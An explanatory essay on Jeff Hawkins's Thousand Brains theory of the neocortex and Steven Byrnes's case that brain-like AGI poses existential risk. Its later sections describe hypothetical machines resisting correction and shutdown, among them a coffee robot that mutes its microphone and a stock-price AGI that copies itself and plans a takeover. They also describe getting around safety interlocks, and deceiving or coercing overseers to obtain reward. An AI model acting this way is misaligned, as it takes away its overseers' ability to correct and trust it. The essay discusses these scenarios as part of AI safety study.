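# Steven Byrnes on Jeff Hawkins, Numenta and other brain-inspired AGI programs

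## Who are Byrnes and Hawkins, and what do they agree on about the brain?

Steven Byrnes is a physicist who now works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can figure things out and get things done across domains the way people and groups of people can. Jeff Hawkins is an engineer and neuroscientist who founded Palm, the maker of the PalmPilot handheld computer. He later co-founded Numenta, a company that studies the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, to build intelligent machines. Both men think that the neocortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm, that researchers can work out what it is, and that a machine running something similar would be an AGI. Byrnes calls such a machine "brain-like AGI". It would use the main algorithmic ingredients of human intelligence, whether engineers copied them from the brain or reinvented them,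 but would not simulate a whole brain. Byrnes thinks such machines pose an existential risk, and Hawkins disagrees.

Hawkins earned a degree in electrical engineering at Cornell. In 1986 he enrolled in biophysics at Berkeley, but his proposal for a doctorate on the theory of the neocortex failed. He returned to computers, developed one of the first successful tablets, founded Palm in 1992 and then co-founded Handspring, whose Treo became a model for later smartphones, according to the Computer History Museum's *Jeff Hawkins* (2026). In 2002 he started his own institute for theoretical neuroscience, and in 2004 he published *On Intelligence*, written with Sandra Blakeslee. On its first page, which the website Information Philosopher reproduces, he says he wants to understand the brain "in a detailed nuts and bolts engineering way" and to build machines that work as it does. In 2005 he founded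 Numenta with Dileep George and Donna Dubinsky, Palm's first chief executive, to develop technology from his theory, according to the profile *Jeff Hawkins* by STVP, a Stanford entrepreneurship program. He published his second book about the brain, *A Thousand Brains*, in 2021.

Byrnes has a physics doctorate from Berkeley and worked as a physicist in academia and industry, according to the notes to his Foresight Institute talk, *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*. He was blogging about AGI safety as a hobby by 2019, had made it his job by 2021, and has had funding from the Astera Institute since August 2022. He gives Hawkins full credit for first interesting him in the idea that neuroscience might lead to AGI. Andrew Ng, a prominent deep-learning researcher, has also said that Hawkins helped convince him, as a young professor, that one simple learning algorithm could reach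 AGI if scaled up. Ng went on to build deep neural networks, which Hawkins considers the wrong algorithm.

### Why the brain might be simpler than it looks

Hawkins has two answers to the many neuroscientists who think the brain is far too complicated for anyone to copy its principles into a machine this century. One study distinguishes 180 areas in the human cortex alone, and neuroscientists publish some 50,000 papers a year.

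One is to leave out most of the brain's parts. Hawkins calls the neocortex the "new brain" and everything else the "old brain". Spread flat, the human neocortex would be the size of a large dinner napkin and about 2.5 millimeters thick. Hawkins thinks it produces almost everything that people call intelligence, from vision and language to engineering. Crocodiles care for their young and navigate without a proper neocortex, so the old brain can support a complex life, but not a human kind of intelligence. The old brain contains a disproportionate share of the brain's anatomical complexity, and Hawkins thinks an engineer who wants to build intelligence doesn't need to understand it.

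The adult neocortex is still complex, but Hawkins separates its learning algorithm from what it has learned. Similarly, the units in a trained deep neural network respond to many intricate patterns that no programmer designed, but the training procedure, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to reduce error, can be stated in a few lines. Someone building a machine could therefore let the algorithm develop its own speech processing, without first studying how adults process speech sounds, a subject that could occupy a psychologist for a whole career.

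All this assumes that the whole neocortex runs one algorithm. This hypothesis, called cortical uniformity, goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle in the 1970s, and Hawkins gives four pieces of evidence for it. First, the detailed circuits look remarkably alike in regions for sight, touch and language. Second, the human neocortex expanded within a few million years, which is probably too little time for evolution to discover many new complex abilities but enough to make more copies of one thing. Third, blind people use their visual cortex for other tasks. Fourth, people can write software and make ice cream, which natural selection cannot have prepared them to do. The fourth point is the weakest, since a brain with many specialized learning algorithms might also pick up new skills. The reuse of visual cortex is harder to explain that way, because the same tissue takes on a different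 kind of work.

Byrnes accepts uniformity with caveats in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (2022, revised January 2026), part of his introductory series on brain-like AGI. The cortex has three layers in some places and six or more in others, and its regions differ in cell shapes and wiring. He compares these differences to different settings of a single learning algorithm. His best evidence is that the three-layer and six-layer kinds blend gradually into each other. Two unrelated algorithms would not do that, because no series of small changes turns a sorting program into a logic solver with a useful program at every step.

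One of Byrnes's readers pointed out in 2021 that a single algorithm could still be too intricate for people to understand. Byrnes first considered replying that much of the processing happens within clusters of about 100 neurons, but he conceded that this was not very compelling, because very small systems can defy analysis. He preferred to argue that if the same algorithm learns to parse a scene, put on a shoe and design a rocket engine, it has to rely on very general regularities, such as that things recur and that things consist of other things. This makes simplicity plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone is close to finding the algorithm. Hawkins thinks he is close, and said in 2019 that the hard part was over and that machines with human-like intelligence could arrive in less than 20 years, provided that AI researchers took up his ideas.

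### The Thousand Brains theory

*A Thousand Brains* makes a more definite proposal about the algorithm than the earlier book did. Hawkins pictures the neocortex as about 150,000 cortical columns side by side, each about a square millimeter in area and spanning the full thickness of the cortex, though in a real brain they have no sharp borders. Each column builds its own models. A column that receives touch input from a fingertip learns what that fingertip will feel as it moves over a coffee cup. A column in the visual cortex learns what its patch of the visual field will contain as the eye or the cup moves.

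To predict the next sensation, a column needs to register where on the cup its input comes from. Hawkins proposes that it stores each sensation with its location in a reference frame, a set of coordinates attached to the object. He bases this mechanism on grid cells, which help animals keep track of their position in a space. Neuroscientists discovered these cells in 2005 in a region next to the hippocampus. Hawkins thinks the neocortex has them too, and uses them to represent cups, staplers and eventually ideas.

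In 2019, after listening to a podcast interview with Hawkins, Byrnes worked out a one-dimensional toy version of how grid cells encode position. It has three modules of 9, 10 and 11 cells, with one cell active at a time in each. A step to the right moves the activity one cell along in every module, a step to the left moves it one cell back, and the activity wraps round at the ends. If the cells are numbered from zero and cell 0 starts active in all three modules, then after 100 steps to the right the active cells are 1, 0 and 1, the remainders when 100 is divided by 9, 10 and 11. The first module alone repeats every 9 steps, but because no two of the sizes share a factor, the combination of all three repeats only after 9 × 10 × 11 = 990 steps. The 30 cells can therefore distinguish 990 positions. With more modules, there are so many combinations that the brain can start each new room or object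 at a random point in the code, and two of them will hardly ever collide.

The brain must also relate the positions of objects to one another. If a mug has a picture on it, for example, the brain must convert a place on the picture into a place on the mug. Hawkins proposes that "displacement cells" do this by addition inside each module. In the toy example, a shift of 25 steps has the code 7, 5, 3. Adding this to 1, 0, 1, the code for position 100, gives 8, 5, 4, the code for position 125.

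The theory gets its name from the way columns vote on what they are sensing. When someone reaches into a box and touches an object with four fingers, the columns for each finger try to match its sensations to objects they have already learned. One touch may fit several objects, but connections between the columns let them settle on the object that fits all the touches. Neuroscientists have long wondered where the brain combines its senses into a single model of the world. Hawkins answers that the brain has thousands of partial models that vote, rather than a single one.

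Byrnes was impressed, with reservations. He thought the grid-cell arithmetic was an ingenious way around the limits of biology, but not something AI should imitate. He was unsure whether each column should have its own model. Columns can only vote if there is some mapping between their concepts, so a single shared model might work better, unless the mapping is too fuzzy for the concepts to merge. Hawkins's account of abstract thought seemed to him the sketchiest part. Hawkins believes that even logarithms have a reference frame, but he has not shown in detail how that would work. He also has no algorithm ready to code, only a list of ingredients he considers essential, with many details still to fill in.

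The theory also implies that a machine built like the brain would be hard to interpret. It would have thousands of entries for "shirt" instead of one, including an entry for how a shirt on the floor feels to the sole of the left foot. Byrnes guessed that interpreting one second of such a machine's thought might take 1,000 person-years, at least without help from AI.

### Where Byrnes redraws the line

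The terms "old brain" and "new brain" come from the "triune brain", a theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularized in the 1960s and 1970s, in which evolution laid a neocortex over a limbic system over a reptile's brain. Byrnes calls that theory rubbish in *Two subsystems* (2022, revised January 2026). Birds and reptiles have a counterpart of the neocortex called the pallium, and the earliest vertebrates already had its precursor half a billion years ago. The researcher Tegan McCaslin compared the bird pallium with the primate neocortex and found no obvious difference in intelligence for the same number of neurons. The thalamus, basal ganglia, cerebellum and hippocampus, which Hawkins counts as "old", all contribute alongside the neocortex to abilities such as language and music.

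Byrnes nevertheless judged Hawkins "correct in spirit" and also divided the brain in two, but he drew the boundary in a different place. He separates the parts that learn from scratch from those that don't. A part learns from scratch if its outputs are no more useful to the animal than chance until it has learned something within that animal's life. The parts that do so make up his Learning Subsystem: the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and a few others, together more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It holds innate reactions and drives, and it sends the Learning Subsystem signals, including reward, that shape what the animal learns to do. Byrnes suggests that a squirrel and a human may have rather similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the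 human's rewards social status. He and Hawkins disagree about risk because they disagree about what should replace those rewards in a machine.

A cortex that learns from scratch is still not a blank slate, because its learning rules, large-scale wiring and learning rates are innate. Some innate behavior may also depend on learning. Byrnes imagines a bird that hatches with a built-in sense of how a good song should sound and learns by trial and error to produce one.

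Comparing species gives the new boundary some support. The telencephalon, a region that mostly overlaps with the learning cortex and striatum, makes up 87 percent of the brain in humans, 79 percent in chimpanzees, 77 percent in certain parrots, 51 percent in chickens, 45 percent in crocodiles and 22 percent in frogs. The parrots are the most informative case because they have no new brain under Hawkins's division. Byrnes finds the pattern obvious and concludes that recognizably intelligent, flexible behavior needs a massively scaled-up Learning Subsystem. However, the proportion is a crude measure because it leaves out how many neurons an animal has.

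### Who rejects learning from scratch

If Byrnes is right, the cortex does nothing useful until it has learned to, so anything useful a newborn does without learning must come from outside the cortex. He cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that cortical control of the eyes, face, head and limbs is absent at birth and emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. He also admits that this kind of evidence can easily mislead. Researchers have disputed for decades whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, because newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months, an infant's abilities may already be learned, since it has been awake for about 4 million seconds.

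He also argues that a genome of under a gigabyte could hardly specify each connection of the human cerebellum's roughly 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in many combinations. If the fine wiring is random, whatever receives the output has to learn what to do with it. This is a good argument for the cerebellum and the hippocampus, but it applies less widely in the neocortex, where many but not all areas have granule cells.

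The firmest opposition comes from psychologists who think that evolution equipped the mind with specialized modules. Byrnes puts Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker in this camp, along with Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as probabilistic programs. Other researchers speak of "evolutionary pretraining", meaning that the cortex does learn but starts life with useful abilities. A third group discusses learning and innateness without considering that the cortex and the brainstem might differ radically in how much they learn. Byrnes's examples are two papers from 2019, one by Tony Zador and one by Blake Richards and 31 co-authors.

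This sorting is Byrnes's own, and he calls it a caricature. He counts Hawkins, George and the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among the likely supporters. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) says any adequate account must describe the neocortex as approximating a general-purpose learning algorithm that can scale to human-level intelligence. O'Reilly and Byrnes both hold positions at Astera, so their views are not quite independent. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises Byrnes's division as a remarkable synthesis of the literature. As far as Byrnes can tell, most neuroscientists have never posed the question in these terms.

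### The challenge from language models

Hawkins and Byrnes also agree that AGI will need an algorithm like the cortex's, and that the large language models behind today's chatbots do not have one. In a Numenta interview quoted in the forum thread *Seeking a Jeff Hawkins quote*, Hawkins said that he does not oppose "more limited forms of AI, such as ChatGPT", but that machines with our kind of intelligence will work similarly to the brain. Byrnes believes that the cortical algorithm is both different from language models and more powerful.

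Results from 2026 cast serious doubt on this premise. The evaluator METR rates a model by the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put that length at up to 27 hours for public models, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and found that it doubled roughly every 3.6 months. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, introduced the measure and reported a best score of 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. An internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit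 distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions, as the mathematician Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026).

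Byrnes replied before most of this happened. In 2023, in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he described himself as someone who expected language models to level off before they could transform the world. In June 2026 he added a note that he regretted the word "plateau". He pointed out that chess engines still improve with every release and are not going to take over the world. He thought language models might likewise keep improving at some things and always stay bad at others that matter more. This position is more defensible than the old one, but also harder to refute, because no amount of progress counts against it unless Byrnes says which abilities will stay missing.

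In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (January 2026), Byrnes proposes a test: write a business plan, found a company and grow it over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human intervention. He thought that the models of the time fell "wildly, comically short" of this. They could do pieces of the work, but a person had to keep assigning tasks and holding the project together. METR's trend is more relevant to this test than the Remote Labor Index, where a client has already defined each project. If founding such a company took one skilled person five working years, or about 10,000 hours, a horizon of 27 hours would have to double between eight and nine more times, which would take around two and a half years at the present rate. This estimate is too optimistic, because a company of that size takes many people's work and because METR's tasks have checkable answers,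 while most business decisions do not. Still, it suggests that models could eventually pass the test if the trend continues.

The mathematical results challenge a different part of his case. Byrnes holds that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly by imitating human text, and so cannot figure things out beyond what humans already know, as societies of people can. But language models have settled conjectures that mathematicians had failed to settle for generations, which is hard to reconcile with his view, at least in a field where a proof can be checked. He can still argue that the models cannot work autonomously over long periods, and that a group of them could not build language and science from nothing, as humans did.

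Someone can agree that language models are missing an ingredient but doubt that it lies in the cortex. A reader who had worked on models of the basal ganglia told Byrnes that the obvious gap in language models was that they had nothing like the regions beneath the cortex. If so, AGI might be a language model with additions. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses how new a new paradigm would have to be, and predicts that AGI will share neural networks, and probably deep learning, with today's chatbots. These views are compatible with Hawkins and Byrnes's shared account of the brain, because the cortex could run a single learning algorithm, as both believe, and engineers could still reach AGI first by another method. Byrnes accepts that possibility, and defends his own work partly as a hedge, because far fewer safety researchers are preparing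 for brain-like AGI.

When pressed for a date in January 2026, Byrnes said he expected superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, or between 2031 and 2051. He added that it might take less than 5 years or more than 25. Hawkins's 2019 estimate ends in 2039, well inside Byrnes's range.

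## Why does Hawkins see no existential risk, and how does Byrnes answer him?

In *‘AI will not destroy humanity’*, a ChatGPT-era interview for Jiemian News, Sima asked Hawkins about the risks of AI. Hawkins named misinformation and warfare but saw no direct existential risk, and he referred readers to his book, *A Thousand Brains*, for the reasons. The book devotes a chapter of about ten pages to the question, and part of his case comes in the chapter before it. Hawkins had read the warnings about intelligent machines and felt that they were written "without any understanding of what intelligence is".

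### Hawkins's case

Hawkins expects engineers to build safety features into intelligent machines, as they do with other products. His car, for example, responds to the pedals until it detects an obstacle, and then it brakes whatever the driver does. He compares this to the first two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm people and must otherwise obey them.

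He also thinks that machines will have dangerous drives only if someone designs them in. He sees intelligence as a learned model of the world, which, like a map, has no goals of its own. A machine would therefore want to copy itself only if its designers deliberately gave it that desire. He accepts that machines need some goals, since robots sent to build on Mars would have to do the work rather than lie in the sun all day.

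Finally, Hawkins considers goal misalignment, in which a machine pursues a harmful goal and people can't stop it. He thinks this requires two improbable things. The machine must accept its first order and ignore all later ones, and he asks why anyone would design one that way. It must also have enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it, which would mean controlling most of the world's communications, production and transportation. A machine in charge of nuclear weapons could use blackmail instead, but he says societies already guard against human blackmailers, for instance by requiring several people to launch a missile.

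Hawkins also made the point about later orders in a Numenta research meeting on *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about the dangers of AGI, using himself as the example. He said that he too might pursue something aggressively, but would say OK if someone asked him to stop.

Members of Numenta's forum disagreed about this part of the book. Byrnes started a long thread there in 2021, *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, by posting his own review. He disagreed with much of what Hawkins wrote about risk but was delighted that Hawkins had written about it at all. He wrote that anyone trying to reverse-engineer the neocortex needs to ask "What if we succeed?" One member called this part of the book irresponsible because it encourages AI researchers to carry on without taking moral and political responsibility for their work, and complained that it ignores the existing research on alignment.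 Another replied that Hawkins repeatedly urges care.

### The neocortex and its Judge

Byrnes doesn't find any of Hawkins's arguments unreasonable. He sees each as the start of an idea for avoiding catastrophe, but thinks problems appear when someone tries to work out the details. He uses Hawkins's own account of motivation to show this.

Hawkins imagines a conversation between a hungry animal's old brain and its neocortex. The old brain wants food. The neocortex replies that two places had food in the past, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live, and it has no preference between them. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so it releases chemicals that make the neocortex drop the plan to cross the field. Byrnes draws this as a diagram with two boxes, a neocortex-like learner that proposes plans and a component he calls the Judge that marks them as good or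 bad.

Someone building a machine on this pattern has to decide what code goes into the Judge. Byrnes argues that the Judge generally shouldn't be another intelligent system that understands the world, because that system would need its own motivations, and so its own Judge. He therefore assumes the Judge will be a fairly simple program written by people.

A simple Judge must memorize a lot. Suppose a robot's goal is to build the infrastructure for a Mars colony. It needs a machine to produce oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant, but there is none. The robot has to think up ways of getting some, and the Judge has to favor the promising ones, even though it has no concept of a lubricant.

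Byrnes's solution is to pass value backward along the chain. The Judge starts with a high score for the colony. When the learner imagines a plan in which an oxygen machine leads to the colony, the Judge stores the pattern of activity for "oxygen machine" as probably good. Later the gear gains value from the oxygen machine, and the lubricant gains value from the gear. The Judge ends up with a large database of patterns that it has marked good or bad without understanding any of them. Byrnes thinks the human brain does the same, partly in the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex. He also thinks a machine would need this mechanism to pursue subgoals.

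Byrnes used the word "Judge" to stay close to the book. In his usual terms, the Judge is the reward function, the code that scores what happens. The machine does model-based reinforcement learning, meaning it learns a model of the world, plans with it, and learns from reward what to aim for. But a programmer using either set of terms still wouldn't know how to make the robot want a Mars colony. Byrnes called that a wide-open problem, and thought in 2021 that he might be the only person working on it for neocortex-like machines.

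### Two ways to get the wrong goal

The rule in the Judge may fail to capture what its designers wanted, which Byrnes calls outer misalignment. He imagines a machine that runs a company. The shareholders have sued to make sure the machine's Judge rewards a higher share price and nothing else. For a year or two, the machine makes good business decisions. As it learns more, it works out how to hack the stock exchange and set the price to infinity. To stop anyone from undoing this, it copies itself across the internet, earns money, hires freelancers who unknowingly assemble a pandemic virus for it, and prepares to take over military robots.

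The story is extravagant and assumes a machine far more capable than any person, but its starting point is modest. The rule scores the share price, and running a good company is only one way to raise it. Byrnes expects readers to object that share price was obviously a bad goal. He asks them which goal they would use instead, and how they would write it as code for a Judge that doesn't understand the world. Any such code will probably simplify what they want, and a capable machine that pursues the simplified goal may act very differently from one that pursues the intended goal.

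Inner misalignment occurs when the values stored in the database differ from the scores the Judge's rule would give the real consequences. For example, the Mars robot's database might still assign a high value to oxygen machines after the colony had all the oxygen it needed. Byrnes's own example is Hawkins, whose book has a subsection called "How the neocortex can thwart the old brain" and presents this as an excellent idea. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins plans to thwart the system that gave him his motivations, yet can't see what might go wrong when engineers put a similar system into a machine.

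Byrnes later told a reader on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, that he doesn't believe in separate "new brain motivations". He thinks that an urge to eat candy and an urge to be someone children look up to are the same kind of thing, and that both come from innate drives. If so, Hawkins's wish to overrule his old brain also came from his old brain, probably from its social instincts, and his example involves conflicting drives as much as learned values gone wrong. Even so, it shows that a learner can come to treat part of its own reward system as an obstacle, which is what a designer should worry about.

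### Why a safety feature is harder to build than a car's brakes

Byrnes favors safety features, but he doubts that they will work like automatic braking, because a car doesn't try to get around its brakes. Suppose engineers want to prevent an AGI from copying itself. If the safety interlock is intelligent enough to recognize every attempt, it needs motivations, which brings back the problem of the Judge. A simple program might detect and block copying of the source code, but an AGI that wants to copy itself will look for a way to disable or get around the program, and the AGI is much more intelligent than the program.

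Byrnes would install the simple interlock anyway, because it could prevent accidents early on, while the machine is still learning and not very capable. Later, the interlock will keep working only if the machine is motivated to keep it. A machine with the right motivations would even repair a broken interlock, but giving it those motivations is the original problem.

The alternative is an interlock that no intelligence could break. Marcus Hutter and colleagues have described one with airtight boxes, Faraday cages and laser interlocks. Byrnes thinks it belongs in a heist movie, but he grants that it could work. At the Numenta meeting, someone suggested a gentler safeguard, in which the machine proposes each action and waits for a person to approve it. Byrnes said this would be an amazing advance if anyone could achieve it. But a programmer controls things like the inputs, the learning settings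 and the reward, and Byrnes knows of no way to set them that guarantees honest and complete proposals.

### The coffee robot

Hawkins's strongest point is that nobody would design a machine to ignore later orders. Byrnes answers that many different goals give an agent the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and keeping its goals unchanged. This insight, called instrumental convergence, is usually credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Byrnes borrows an example from Russell in which a robot wants only to fetch coffee, and its owner is walking over to ask for tea instead.

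In an example with invented numbers, the chance that coffee arrives is 0.05 if the robot hears the new order, because it will then switch to tea, and 0.90 if it mutes its microphone. The Judge scores each plan by the chance of coffee, so the robot mutes its microphone. It would fetch tea once it had heard the order, but its goal is still coffee when it chooses between the plans.

Suppose the designer now adds a term for obedience and subtracts 1 point whenever the robot turns off its microphone near its owner. Muting then scores −0.10 and hearing the order scores 0.05, so the robot listens. But it could go into the kitchen and shut the door before its owner comes within earshot, which gives a 0.85 chance of coffee with no penalty.

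| Plan | Score for coffee alone | Score with the obedience term |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the new order | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mute the microphone | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Shut the kitchen door first | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The designer could add a penalty for shutting doors, and then another for the robot's next trick. To penalize every such trick at once, the Judge would have to recognize what counts as avoiding an order, which a simple program can't do. The penalty must also be large enough relative to the reward for the task. If success at the task were worth 100 points instead of 1, muting would score 89 and hearing the order 5, and the robot would mute its microphone again. The designer must then decide whose orders count. One of Hawkins's colleagues said at the meeting that a machine that took orders from anyone would be very dangerous.

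Byrnes agrees that nobody should give a robot such a single-minded goal, and that "fetch the coffee unless I tell you otherwise" would be much better. But he worries about installing that better goal. If the process is gradual and error-prone, and if most goals lead to self-preservation, then skilled and well-meaning people will sometimes produce a machine that resists correction.

Byrnes thinks a machine with a goal would resist being switched off only if it could plan far ahead, was aware of itself and its surroundings, and could reason across many domains. Researchers are trying to build systems that lack one of these abilities, but he thinks nobody has yet specified exactly what such a system should be like. When Hawkins remarked that he would simply stop if asked, Byrnes replied with the example of a novelist halfway through a masterpiece. She doesn't want to die before she finishes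 it, and for the same reason she would refuse brain surgery that removed her wish to write.

If Byrnes is right, the two conditions Hawkins considers improbable are not independent. A machine that wants to avoid correction has a reason to gather money, copies of itself and influence, so the first condition makes the second more likely. But the machine may not be able to gain such power, and in the review Byrnes says little about whether it could, beyond the story of the share price.

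In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some language models placed in staged situations acted to avoid shutdown or protect their goals. Byrnes thinks these results are weak evidence about how brain-like AGI would behave, because it would learn from reward what to want and work out its own plans instead of mostly imitating human text.

### Would other AGIs stop a rogue one?

One forum member objected in *My "Thousand Brains" book review* that the share-price AGI would not be the only powerful one. The FBI and the Defense Department would also have AGIs, which would treat a rogue AGI as a threat.

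Byrnes asked the member to imagine working as a programmer at the FBI, whose new supercomputer spends 90 percent of its processing power on a neocortex-like algorithm and reserves 10 percent for the Judge. Byrnes asked what code should go into the Judge so that the system follows the FBI's orders in letter and in spirit. The member suggested rewarding the system for the number of rogue AIs it caught, but admitted that this had similar problems to the share price. For instance, it would give the system a reason to want more rogue AIs.

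The reply shows that people can't rely on friendly AGIs for protection until they know how to make one, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Several misaligned machines with different goals might obstruct each other, and it would be harder for any one of them to seize control than for a lone machine among ordinary computers. The objection therefore makes a single, unopposed takeover less plausible and supports Hawkins's doubt that a machine could command enough resources to resist everyone. It is less reassuring about what would happen to people while such machines competed.

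### Could a better reward solve the problem?

The same member thought the Judge should use many signals, as animals do. He argued that pornography is less rewarding than sex because it lacks touch, taste, smell and interaction, so the old brain is hard to fool. Likewise, the machine that runs the company could lose points for every lawsuit against it.

Byrnes didn't answer this directly. More signals would probably help, since the machine would have to cheat on all of them at once, but a clever machine could reduce lawsuits by hiding the evidence. The member's own example can also be used against the argument, because people do watch pornography. In an earlier forum discussion, Byrnes had granted that humans have many conflicting goals, but he pointed out that they still make long-term plans for the goals they hold strongly, as Hawkins has done in trying to understand the brain. He thought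 this was enough for the argument about risk to hold.

He also doubted that a mixture of goals would last in a machine that could edit its own connections. Whenever he reads about the crates in which farmers keep pregnant pigs, he resolves to stop eating pork, but the resolve fades and he eats it again. If he could edit his brain, he might make the resolve permanent. A machine that repeatedly edited itself in this way could delete every drive that conflicted with one goal.

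Another objection was that the coffee robot's goal never changes. The robot is rewarded for pleasing its owner, so when he asks for tea, bringing tea will please him. That goal does remove the conflict. If the Judge scored plans by the chance that the owner gets what he now wants, hearing the order might score 0.90 and muting the microphone 0.10, with no penalty needed. Byrnes agreed that this was a good goal without the obvious problems of "fetch the coffee", and said that a good way to install it would be a giant leap forward. Another member proposed training networks to recognize human emotions. But a Judge built on those networks would reward signs of pleasure, which a robot could learn to produce by flattery or deception.

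The owner could also reward the robot himself, with a remote control that has a "good" button and a "bad" one. Byrnes replied that the robot might come to like any of three things. If it likes having its owner approve of its behavior and press the "good" button, it may deceive him when it expects to get away with it. If it likes having him press the button, whatever he thinks, it may enslave him and force him to press it. If it likes the button being pressed, no matter who presses it, it may kill him and press the button itself. All three robots would behave alike during ordinary training, when the owner approves and presses the button freely. Byrnes didn't know which of them training would produce, or whether one robot might like all three things and feel conflicted. He thought the button was promising only if researchers could look inside the machine and reward it for doing the right thing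 for the right reason.

### Does the Judge have to be simple?

Another member suggested in *My "Thousand Brains" book review* that people could do the Judge's work themselves by connecting directly to the artificial cortex and marking its patterns as good or bad, leaving a database in charge while they slept. He admitted that people might be too slow. If Byrnes's guess about how long it would take to interpret such a machine's thoughts is even roughly right, people would be far too slow without a lot of help from AI.

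Byrnes had argued that a Judge must either understand the world and need motivations, or be simple and easily outwitted. The most damaging objection to the review's argument came from a LessWrong reader, who expected the Judge to be a complicated neural network trained mainly to recognize patterns. Such a network might fit neither description, because it could know a good deal about the world without having motivations of its own. It might, for example, recognize that shutting the kitchen door was another way of avoiding an order, even if no programmer had listed that trick.

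Byrnes said he was open to this, and that he had assumed a simple Judge to keep the review readable for newcomers. He also allowed for a tower of AGIs, each steering the next, though he didn't know what would go at the bottom. He asked how anyone would train the network, and whether they would show it 5,000 examples of a machine accepting correction and 5,000 of a machine resisting it.

The reader's question is fair, but it is about how well training works, whereas the review had argued from the stupidity of hand-written code. The objection doesn't rebut all of Byrnes's case for risk, and the reader didn't think it did. A trained Judge will make some mistakes, and a learner that searches for high-scoring plans will tend to find plans the Judge wrongly scores high. The more capable the learner becomes, the further its plans will be from the Judge's training examples.

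## Could intelligent machines be built without goals of their own?

In its strongest form, Hawkins's position is that a machine could be intelligent without wanting anything, so nobody would have to work out what to put in its Judge. He bases this on a comparison between a learned world model and a map, which has no goals. In a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he also compared the world model to an architect's model of a house. An architect can use the model to see how far the garage is from the swimming pool, but the model doesn't include a preference about where either should go.

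Hawkins thinks a machine with an artificial neocortex could understand the world deeply and still not care whether anyone switched it off or destroyed it. He says people want to live because evolution built that desire into them.

### A piece of cortex in a dish

In *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, a member of Numenta's forum thought that Byrnes was picturing a robot with drives, while Hawkins was probably picturing a slice of artificial cortex in a dish that recognizes patterns and predicts the future better than people can. In this picture, a person asks the slice whether it will rain next month, and it gives a prediction. The person supplies every purpose and may not even reward the slice for a good answer. The member didn't know whether the same arrangement could drive a car or explore Mars.

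Another member doubted that even the slice could work without drives. A question is a sensory input and an answer is a motor output, and the member couldn't see how a system without drives would choose one output over another. But a fixed rule is enough to make that choice. A weather program needs no drive to print the most probable forecast, because its programmer wrote that instruction.

It is harder to explain how the slice would learn so much. Hawkins says that brains learn through movement. A person has to walk from room to room and open the doors to learn a new house, and Hawkins expects a machine on the internet to learn similarly, by following links. Something has to choose which links to follow. Byrnes pointed out that an intelligence wandering in a forest could keep improving its models of insects, dirt or clouds. If its programmers wanted it to learn something in particular, they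 would need an artificial midbrain to direct its attention and reward it. A simple rule, such as going wherever its predictions are worst, might guide some of this learning, but a machine with that rule, unlike a map, already prefers some experiences to others.

Hawkins's more recent account of the cortex makes it look even less like a map. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, from around 2025, he said that every cortical column seems to have a motor output, so even the lowest levels of the cortex generate behavior. This doesn't mean the cortex has goals, but a system that moves to learn needs a way to select its movements.

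### How Hawkins defended the view after the book

In July 2021 Hawkins debated the risks with the writer Sam Harris on Harris's podcast. Harris argued that machines would think so much faster than people that even their makers wouldn't understand what was going on inside them, and that there must be countless ways to stumble into danger. Hawkins replied that there was risk, but not existential risk, according to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a listener's account. He thought worried people were confusing how humans have treated animals and each other with how an intelligent machine would behave. He said engineers could put bad things into computers, just as they could make bad cars, but "we don't do that." The listener wasn't reassured, because norms like this can break down. Byrnes thinks well-meaning engineers could produce a dangerous goal by accident, so his worry applies even if everyone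 follows the norm.

Hawkins told Fridman soon afterwards that Harris had been relying on intuition, while he himself was talking about something he understood and was building. He compared the machine to an ordinary computer, which can't decide to add a register (a small storage unit) to its own circuits, whatever software it runs. Fridman objected that engineers can understand how a recommendation algorithm works without foreseeing how it will change society once millions of people use it. Hawkins agreed that people can't predict every use of a technology, but thought some things are impossible unless somebody goes out of their way to make them happen.

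The register is a poor comparison for goals. It shows that a machine's basic learning procedure might stay fixed, but Hawkins's own theory separates that procedure from what the machine learns. If a machine learns from reward what to pursue, an engineer could understand the procedure perfectly without knowing which goals the machine would develop.

Hawkins also told Fridman that a map on its own is inert, so an intelligent machine needs a physical or virtual body, goals and safeguards as well as a neocortex. He called how to build these in "a very interesting problem", which is close to what Byrnes had been saying. He described AI as a dangerous technology and said he was worried about it, though not because he thought a machine would develop its own purposes and ignore people's.

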